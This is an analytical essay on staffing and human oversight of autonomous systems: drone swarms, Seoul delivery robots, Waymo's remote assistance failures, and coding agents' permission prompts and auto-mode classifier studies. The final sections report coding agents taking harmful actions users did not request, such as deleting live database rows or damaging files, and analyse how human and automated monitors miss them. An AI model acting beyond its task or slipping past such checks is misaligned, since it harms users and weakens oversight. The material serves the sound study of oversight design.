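The swarm commander worked in a room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed them on a three-dimensional model of the town. Before each shift, the team prepared a mission plan with several phases. The commander started each phase and could add more plays, either choosing the robots or letting software choose them. Each robot planned its own route. If other robots blocked its way, it first tried to free itself. If that failed, the commander could send a "nudge" that made a drone climb before looking for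 a new path.

The commander's role therefore combined several kinds of control. The team had set most of the robots' behaviour beforehand, but many phases could not start until the commander gave a signal. Once a play was running, the commander supervised it and could stop it.

#### How the researchers measured workload

Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years. A chest strap recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded their speech, and a meter measured background noise. Every five seconds, software combined these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, the commander also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

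The scores are rough estimates. The eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, probably a large part of the job, and used an average value from a computer model instead. The noise meter failed at some point in every shift, and the software that estimated workload had been trained on a different task, supervising a simulated aircraft. Stress also seems to have raised some scores, since estimated physical effort was sometimes very high for a commander who was doing little physical work.

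Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores (3.1%) indicated overload, and none indicated that the commander had too little to do. The overload rate rose to 16% for roughly 35 minutes on 16 November, when official visitors were watching and the team tried to launch everything at once.

The highest score came while the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The longest stretch of overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was working out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries. Commanding robots in groups had reduced the work of giving orders, but the commander still had to find out what had happened to individual robots.

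#### How many robots were active

The team had 91 real robots ready on 16 November. In the first 35 minutes the commander deployed 74 of them, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different robots, real and simulated combined.

These totals count every robot that took part over a period, so fewer may have been active at any one time. Drone batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and the number of active robots fell steeply after the first launch because the markers neutralised many of them. The largest fleet of the exercise, on 18 November, had 140 real and 60 simulated robots, but both commanders ran it together.

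One person commanded the swarm, but other staff changed batteries and watched for safety problems, and somebody walked through the launch area with a radio device to reactivate neutralised drones. Another OFFSET team divided the command work itself. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a commander set the objectives and followed events, an operator turned the plan into orders for the swarm, and an engineer looked after the robots' health.

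The exercise shows that an expert with a prepared plan and a field crew can direct a fleet of about a hundred real and simulated robots over a shift, with short periods of overload. It is weaker evidence of how an ordinary soldier would cope. It also cannot show how much workload each additional robot adds, because the weather, missions and fleets all changed between shifts.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

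Delivery robots give a better idea of everyday staffing. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food-delivery platform Baemin, has used robots to deliver groceries from a store in Seoul's Gangnam district since February 2025. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports the company's figures after almost two years. The 99.2% in the title is the share of the distance the robots covered without human intervention, not the share of deliveries.

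The number of robots rose from four to more than 20, and the distance they drove by themselves each month from 56 km to more than 7,000 km. Remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their initial level. One operator could oversee two or three robots at first, more than ten by April 2026, and now more than 20, according to 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*.

The fan-out formula accounts for much of this increase. If interventions became eight times rarer but took as long as before, neglect time became about eight times longer. A fan-out of 2 or 3 means that neglect time was originally one or two times the interaction time, so the formula gives a new fan-out of 9 to 17. The rest of the increase may be because operators no longer have to watch every robot continuously. The system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. One operator may also be able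 to manage more robots than the current ratio suggests, since the whole fleet has only slightly more than 20.

The figures come from a company announcement, not a published study, and do not break down the causes of interventions. Kim Byung-oh, Woowa's head of robotics, said in an interview (전, 2026, *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*) that the company was still working on the last 1% or so of driving. Kim mentioned bad weather and unexpected situations, but did not say how often either led to an intervention.

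*A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) has a headline claiming that remote staff steer the robots through every crosswalk. Woowa's figures make this unlikely. On a 2.5 km trip, the remaining 0.8% of the distance is 20 metres, about the width of one large road.

### Why a high autonomous share still needs staff

The distance a robot travels is a poor measure of its operator's work. When a robot stops to wait for help, the operator may spend a minute studying the scene and then move it two metres.

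The fleet drives 7,000 km a month, so 0.8% of the distance is about 56 km, or 1.9 km a day. If each intervention covers 50 metres, there are about 37 a day, or one every 23 minutes of the 14-hour operating day. If each covers 5 metres, there are about 370, or roughly one every two minutes. If each intervention takes a minute of the operator's time, the operator is busy for 4% of the day in the first case and 44% in the second, although the robots drive 99.2% of the distance by themselves in both.

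Even when robots rarely need help, an operator has to be available all day, because nobody knows when the next robot will stop or whether it will stop in the middle of a road. Covering one operator's post for 14 hours a day, seven days a week, takes 98 hours a week, or about two and a half people working 40 hours each. Heavy rain or a new construction site can also stop several robots at once, so a ratio of robots to operators that works on an ordinary day may then be too high.

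The remote operator may not be the only person involved. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports on delivery robots that seemed to travel alone but had field staff following them throughout their routes. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes a site in central Seoul where two to five robots usually operated at a time while a company employee watched from a distance. Neither study shows that Woowa's robots have such escorts today, but a ratio of robots to remote operators would not count any escorts.

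Larger fleets can share operators, which smooths out some of the variation in demand, but they still need many people. Kim expects robot delivery to become profitable with 2,000 to 3,000 robots across South Korea. At 20 robots per operator, a fleet of that size would need 100 to 150 operators on duty when all the robots were running.

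## Driverless taxis and their remote staff

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, grew out of the project that Google redirected after employees dozed off in its prototypes. Its taxis have no safety driver, unlike Uber's test car, but they can send a request for help to a person in an office that may be on another continent. That person helps whichever vehicle needs it, as the operators of Seoul's delivery robots do.

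In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars, with about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for about 43 cars, although some of the cars will have been parked or charging. The ratio is not fan-out, because no agent looks after particular cars. It is also a poor guide to how long a car waits when many cars request help at once.

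### One request for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied, as did Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro. Waymo's letter describes the process in enough detail to follow a single request. Suppose a delivery van is blocking a narrow street:

1. The car is unsure whether to wait or go around, so it sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
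2. Software passes the question to a free agent who has qualified to handle that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras and answers, for example by suggesting a path around the van.
4. The car stays in control in the meantime. If the van drives off, the car can continue without the answer.
5. If the car still needs the answer when it arrives, it checks the advice against what its sensors now show. It then follows the advice, delays it or rejects it.
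6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different city.

Waymo says that its remote agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. In one example Waymo filmed, a car delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

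The agent's role is participatory, but how much the car depends on the agent varies. The agent is not in the loop when the car solves the problem by itself. But if the car stops and needs a reply before it can move, it keeps blocking the road until someone answers.

Other companies divide the work slightly differently. Motional's car sends a proposed plan with its request, and the agent approves it or suggests another. Aurora says its trucks will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds. The need for help can also change as the software improves. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 only about 6% did.

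### Remote driving and delay

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, gives its remote staff more control. They can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, and as a last resort they can drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

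Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, agents had used the tool only in training.

The distinction between advising and driving matters most when the connection is slow. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from its centres in the Philippines. A remote driver in the Philippines would see the road about 250 milliseconds late, and each command would take about another 250 to reach the car, adding about half a second to the driver's own reaction time. In half a second, a car travels about 7 metres at 50 km/h and about 2 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph.

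*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No research or federal standard sets a comparable limit for remote assistance. An agent needs seconds to read a question and study the scene, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a car that is waiting safely. The delay would matter much more if the car needed the agent's help to avoid a collision, but Waymo says it does not design requests for that purpose.

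Waymo also argues that physical distance matters less than the route through the network. Its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the delay from the Philippines is still two-thirds longer. Tesla gave no delay figures, although it is the company whose staff can drive the cars.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of the bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals, but a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

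An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

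All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office says the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim. The assurance is more believable when the car's own sensors can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the path an agent suggests. In Austin, the car asked the agent about something it was unsure of, so it had much less evidence for overruling the answer.

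It could still have combined the agent's answer with its own estimate. In an invented example, the software puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 11%

An 11% risk might be acceptable if a mistake only meant a longer route, but it is far too high for driving past children boarding a bus. A "No" from a second agent would lower the risk to about 0.6% if the two agents' mistakes were independent. They might not be, for instance if glare hid the lights from both.

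The car's ability to reject advice from remote staff does little good unless its threshold for accepting advice rises with the harm a wrong answer could do. In this case the safer choice was easy, because the car had already stopped and only had to wait until the bus withdrew its stop arms.

Markey's office also asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had contributed to the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing cannot explain it. The NTSB gives no reason for the mistake in its preliminary account.

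Waymo's problem with school buses goes beyond one wrong answer. In December 2025, a month before the incident, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update meant to stop them passing school buses illegally. In November 2026 the road safety regulator NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator found that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the new software.

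### The San Francisco blackout

In Austin, a car failed to wait when it should have. Three weeks earlier, on 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars waited when they should have moved.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its service was small. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars had to wait for answers and added to the congestion.

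SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, gives the city's account:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car to make room for others. |
| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. |
| 5.14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way and delays it by 40 minutes. |
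| 5.28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move the car that is blocking the ambulance. |
| 5.43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about another Waymo car, which is blocking a fire crew on its way to a burning building. |
| 5.53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about the fire crew. |
| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars. |

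Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes it missed many others because its staff were busy with the emergency.

Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars were operating in the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, an average of about two per car. Accounts of the blackout often exaggerate the number of cars that stopped. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, gives about the same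 number, but that is the number of stops.

The car eventually drove on in 96% of cases. In the remaining stops, about 64, someone had to collect the car, which agrees with the 63 manual retrievals SFCTA reported. Some long stops were not due to an unanswered question. Waymo pointed out in its filing that some cars were stuck in traffic, and that it was not always possible to tell whether a car had needed remote help to continue.

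Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests had slowed both its hotline and its answers to the cars. "Absolutely we did not perform well," a company representative said, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Dispatchers had also had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

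Waymo has since updated its software to alert the cars to regional power outages, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first. The update reduces the number of questions sent to remote staff by leaving more decisions to the car. It does not help in other emergencies where many cars need assistance at once, such as an earthquake.

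Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, questions in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* whether stopping in traffic is an adequate fallback. Smith writes that a car that waits for help in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, is arguably at Level 3, not Level 4 as Waymo describes it. A Level 4 car is supposed to handle its own fallback, but the SAE's definitions do not say how safe a stopping place has to be. Smith has spent years trying to get a minimum standard added to them.

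### Why average demand is a poor guide

The numbers of agents on duty and requests during the blackout are not public, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It uses the later figure of 70 agents and assumes that each request takes 30 seconds.

Each agent can handle two requests a minute, so 70 agents can handle 140. If 200 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. A car that joins at that point waits about 4.3 minutes (600 ÷ 140) before an agent looks at its request.

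The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If new requests then fall to 100 a minute, the agents shorten the queue by 40 a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it.

Suppose that agents normally receive 100 requests a minute, which keeps 50 of the 70 busy. If the cars' problems are independent of one another, the number of requests usually stays within 10 or 20 of the average. It exceeds 140 in fewer than one minute in 10,000, and the small backlog soon clears. A manager planning for an average day would conclude that 70 agents were more than enough.

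If the power fails and 400 cars each send one extra question about a dark traffic light every four minutes, that adds 100 requests a minute and brings the total to 200. The manager's calculation fails because it relied on the cars having separate problems at different times. In a blackout, hundreds of cars have the same problem for hours, so the agents get no quiet spell in which to catch up.

A larger company would have the same problem. With twice as many cars and staff, ordinary fluctuations in requests would be proportionally smaller, but a blackout that affected the same share of cars would produce 400 requests a minute for agents who can handle 280. The queue would grow by 120 requests a minute instead of 60.

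The stopped cars can also make the queue worse by blocking other cars, which then send requests about a harder problem. If the average request takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the agents can handle only about 93 a minute. The queue's growth is limited because a car already waiting does not send new requests.

Smith suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which would make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. Photographs of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival might spend time on a car that cannot move until another one does.

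Extra staff on standby would help, but a company with enough of them for its worst day would pay most of them to do nothing on nearly every other day. When many cars need the same guidance, it can be cheaper to send it once to all of them. Waymo's update does roughly this by giving the whole fleet information about an outage, so that hundreds of cars don't each have to request guidance about their own junctions. Someone still has to anticipate the problem, or recognise it quickly enough to send out the shared guidance. Smith also points out that an outage could take down the wireless network, leaving the cars without help however many agents were available.

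### What the companies would not disclose

Markey asked the companies how often their vehicles request help and how often the answer changes what the vehicle does, but none of them would say. May Mobility argued that the figures were not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called its data a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not a useful measure, because its cars resolve most of them alone. This is a fair objection to publishing only the number of requests, but also publishing how often the answers change what the vehicle does would address it.

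Waymo's other figures do limit how much time agents can spend on each ride. If 70 agents are on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, so agents can spend an average of at most about 106 seconds on each ride, even with no idle time. Agents therefore cannot be guiding the cars for most of a typical journey. But 106 seconds is enough for three half-minute answers on every ride, so these figures do not show that requests are rare.

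The investigation also found that only Waymo, of the seven companies, had remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to a team in the United States. Markey's office considers a foreign licence an inadequate substitute for an American one. An agent at a US centre made the Austin mistake, but one case is not enough to tell which group makes more errors.

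Waymo also pointed to a 2025 audit in which TÜV SÜD, a certification company, found that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's own guidelines. TÜV SÜD reviewed training and daily operations, and confirmed that the agents were advising the cars, not driving them. Even so, Waymo's remote operation was overwhelmed in December 2025.

The report called for clear federal safety benchmarks for remote assistance, since none exist. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and was working on legislation.

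### California's SB 1246

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) gives the official summary of the law, which requires companies to:

- maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions that may run at the same time;
- employ only remote drivers who are in the United States and hold a licence valid in California;
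- send a local technician immediately after a crash, or when emergency officials ask for one;
- tell local authorities where their cars are, and in what state, if a fleetwide failure may create a hazard or impede emergency services;
- report their response times to the state every quarter.

A company can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle if its car blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Other violations carry fines of up to $5,000.

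The rule on location covers remote drivers, so it does not appear to affect Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who only give advice. It would affect a company that wanted to drive cars remotely, as Tesla does, but from an overseas office.

The rule on capacity addresses the blackout more directly, but as the summary words it, the rule concerns communications. If each agent deals with one car at a time, a company with 70 agents can hold at most 70 sessions at once. Hundreds of other cars could be left waiting even if the network had more than enough capacity for those sessions. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) describes a much stricter rule, apparently from an earlier version of the bill, that required at least one remote worker for every three cars. With all 3,000 of its cars in service, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The official summary of the final law contains no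 such ratio.

A fixed ratio would have protected against surges, but it would have been expensive on ordinary days and given companies little reason to build cars that need less help. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected more broadly to the bill as it stood in April 2026, arguing that it imposed rigid mandates while the state's motor vehicle department was already finishing new regulations. The final law relies more on response times, and the department has until July 2028 to issue guidelines on how quickly a technician should arrive.

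## Coding agents that ask permission

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software for a person. The user types a goal, such as making a login page load faster, and a language model works out how to reach it. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes or needs a person. The agent might read the files behind the login page, edit one, run the project's tests, see two fail, and edit the file again. Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code and has published two studies of how people supervise it.

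The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns that text into commands for the computer and determines which of them need a person's permission. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model and the harness separately because a weak model can have broad access to a company's systems, while a strong one may have no authority to act.

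The commands a coding agent runs can range from listing files to deleting a database. Like a driverless taxi, the agent can stop and ask for help, but it doesn't block traffic while it waits. It usually does nothing until someone answers, and the only harm is delay. That delay can be long because some agents now work through the night, and one that asks a question at midnight may sit idle until morning. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites one run that lasted 25 hours and others that went on for days.

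### Where a person can step in

| What the person does | Role | Timing | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the task and its limits | Participatory for the task, supervisory for the limits | Asynchronous | No work starts, or it starts without limits |
| Approves a plan | Participatory | Either | The agent waits |
| Approves one command | Participatory | Either | The agent waits |
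| Answers the agent's question | Participatory | Either | The agent usually waits |
| Interrupts the agent | Supervisory | Synchronous | The agent carries on |
| Reviews the finished code | Participatory, if the code needs approval before release | Asynchronous | The code waits, but the agent's commands have already run |

Approvals and answers are synchronous if the user responds straight away, and asynchronous if the request waits for the user to come back.

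A coding agent may ask the user to approve a single command or a whole plan. An approval prompt for a command may show a single line of code. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent first lists all the steps it intends to take, and the user can edit them before approving the plan.

Most people combine several of these roles. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About 69% of survey respondents said they interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary, 52% check the result at the end, and 50% set limits beforehand. But 40% also said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

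### From approving to interrupting

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full auto-approval, which removes the prompts, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn.

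Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise. Someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad command before it runs. Someone who has turned off the prompts watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less often.

The figures could also reflect less supervision. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had enough help. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

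The interruption rate also appears to leave out commands that users refuse at a prompt. Suppose a new user sees five prompts in each turn and refuses each prompt with 3% probability, the average rate Anthropic later reported. That user would refuse at least one command in about 14% of turns. Total interventions could therefore fall when the user turns off the prompts, even if interruptions rise from 5% to 9%.

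Users' accounts support both readings. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and nearly as many said they pay less attention once an agent has proved reliable. The February study shows a change of method fairly clearly, but it can't show whether the new method works as well, because nobody counted the mistakes users missed.

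### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's second study, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), did count missed mistakes. A research company recruited and paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

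Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each action in place of the user. It tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed give the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
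|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers would have added very little, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%. This suggests that those commands were harder for people to recognise too.

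Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. The fall resembles the vigilance decrement, but even fresh testers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands, a far higher share than Mackworth's dial-watchers missed. Fatigue therefore explains only a small part of the misses.

Records of ordinary use show similar habits. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. But by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched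 off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented but only 3% of the individual commands. The two rates do not measure the same thing, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap suggests that people use their judgement more when asked about the goal of the work, which they know better than the agent does.

### What testers outside their own projects can show

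The testers worked in a study environment, so they had no files of their own to lose, and they knew less about what was normal in the project than its developers would. A developer protecting their own work might catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But a developer might also catch fewer, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, while a developer may have a deadline and a months-old habit of clicking "approve". One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

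A lack of personal stakes can't fully explain the low figure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people without a software background, who also had nothing real to lose, as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and seven were for actions that overreached, whereas Anthropic's testers had to find one bad command among many routine ones.

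The comparison between people and the automatic check is more reliable than the exact figure for people, because both judged the same commands. The unfamiliar project is also unlikely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since it did not become less familiar during the session. But part of the fall could reflect differences between testers, since those who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

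Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also do not apply to unflagged sessions.

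Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its product work for longer without stopping. In August it made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted that constant approvals don't lead to safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to attacks.

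Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The company had just found that human reviewers perform poorly, but its advice makes more sense given how large the loss could be.

### When asking is worth it

Suppose an agent is about to run a command. Let p be the chance that the command does harm, L the loss if it does, d the chance that a person who sees the prompt catches the problem, and c the loss from asking, including the person's time.

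If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it does ask, the person misses the problem with probability 1 − d, so the expected cost is p × L × (1 − d) + c. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

p × L × d > c

Suppose a command has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1,000 loss (p = 0.001, L = $1,000), and a prompt costs c = $0.20, which is ten seconds of work by someone who costs $72 an hour. At the testers' detection rate of d = 0.136, the prompt prevents an average of $0.136 in losses, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth asking. At d = 0.6, close to the rate in Yan's experiment, the prompt prevents an average of $0.60, so asking is worthwhile.

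The formula also gives the loss above which a prompt is worthwhile. With the same p and c, the loss must exceed about $330 if d is 0.6, $1,470 if d is 0.136, and $4,000 if d is 0.05, the rate late in a long session. A command that could destroy a million-dollar database justifies a prompt even at that last rate, because an inattentive reviewer prevents an average of $50 in losses for 20 cents.

An automatic check raises the possible loss needed to justify a prompt. A person who reviews only the commands the check has allowed catches about 6 more of every 1,053 dangerous commands. At the same p and c, the extra prompt is then worthwhile only if the possible loss is above about $35,000. Many changes to a company's live systems could cause a loss that large, but few commands in an ordinary coding session could. The threshold is rough because it is based on six commands and assumes that people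 wouldn't review prompts more carefully if they saw fewer of them.

The rule doesn't account for harmless commands that a person or an automatic check may block. Anthropic's experiment used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless ones. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but some of those blocks may have been justified. The rule also treats each prompt separately, although answering one may leave the person less attentive to the next.

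### Why asking less often can catch more

Suppose an agent runs 100 commands and four are harmful. If it asks about all 100 and the user catches 5% of the harmful ones, the user stops 0.2 on average. If it asks only about the 20 that look riskiest, those might include three of the harmful commands. A user who sees so few prompts might catch 17% of those three, the rate early in Anthropic's sessions, and stop 0.51 on average. That is more than twice as many, although the user never sees the fourth harmful command.

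With these detection rates, the 20 prompts must include at least 29% of the harmful commands (0.05 ÷ 0.17) to match asking about every command. Good selection also makes each prompt more likely to matter, which gives the user a reason to read it.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the same trade-off with 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The penalty for missing the most dangerous kind of action was 50 times the penalty for a needless prompt. Without reviewer fatigue, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost every action. Turan then added a reviewer who judged the first 25 requests perfectly and became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system asked about every action, compared with 42% when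 it asked about 64% of all actions. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue, so the simulation doesn't show how quickly real people tire.

Yan's experiment offers some evidence against the idea. For a second group of 44 people, a model automatically approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% among those who saw all 18 prompts, so fewer prompts did not make them better at catching it. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but the result is a reason to measure d after cutting the number of prompts instead of assuming it has risen.

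The content of the prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script names the script but does not show what it will do.

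Even a full description of an action is sometimes not enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information a person needs may lie outside the action. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if the agent has just copied its contents elsewhere, but serious if the copy failed ten steps earlier. A prompt that shows only the deletion looks the same in both cases.

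### Choosing what to ask about

If an agent is to ask less often, it needs a rule for choosing the occasions. Three common rules look at different parts of the formula:

| The agent asks when | What the rule estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot undo the action | The size of the loss, L | Costly damage that nobody notices in time to undo |
| The action goes beyond agreed files, tools or tasks | The loss and the chance of harm, p | Unwanted changes inside the boundary |
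| It is unsure what the user wants | The chance of harm, p | Mistakes made with confidence |

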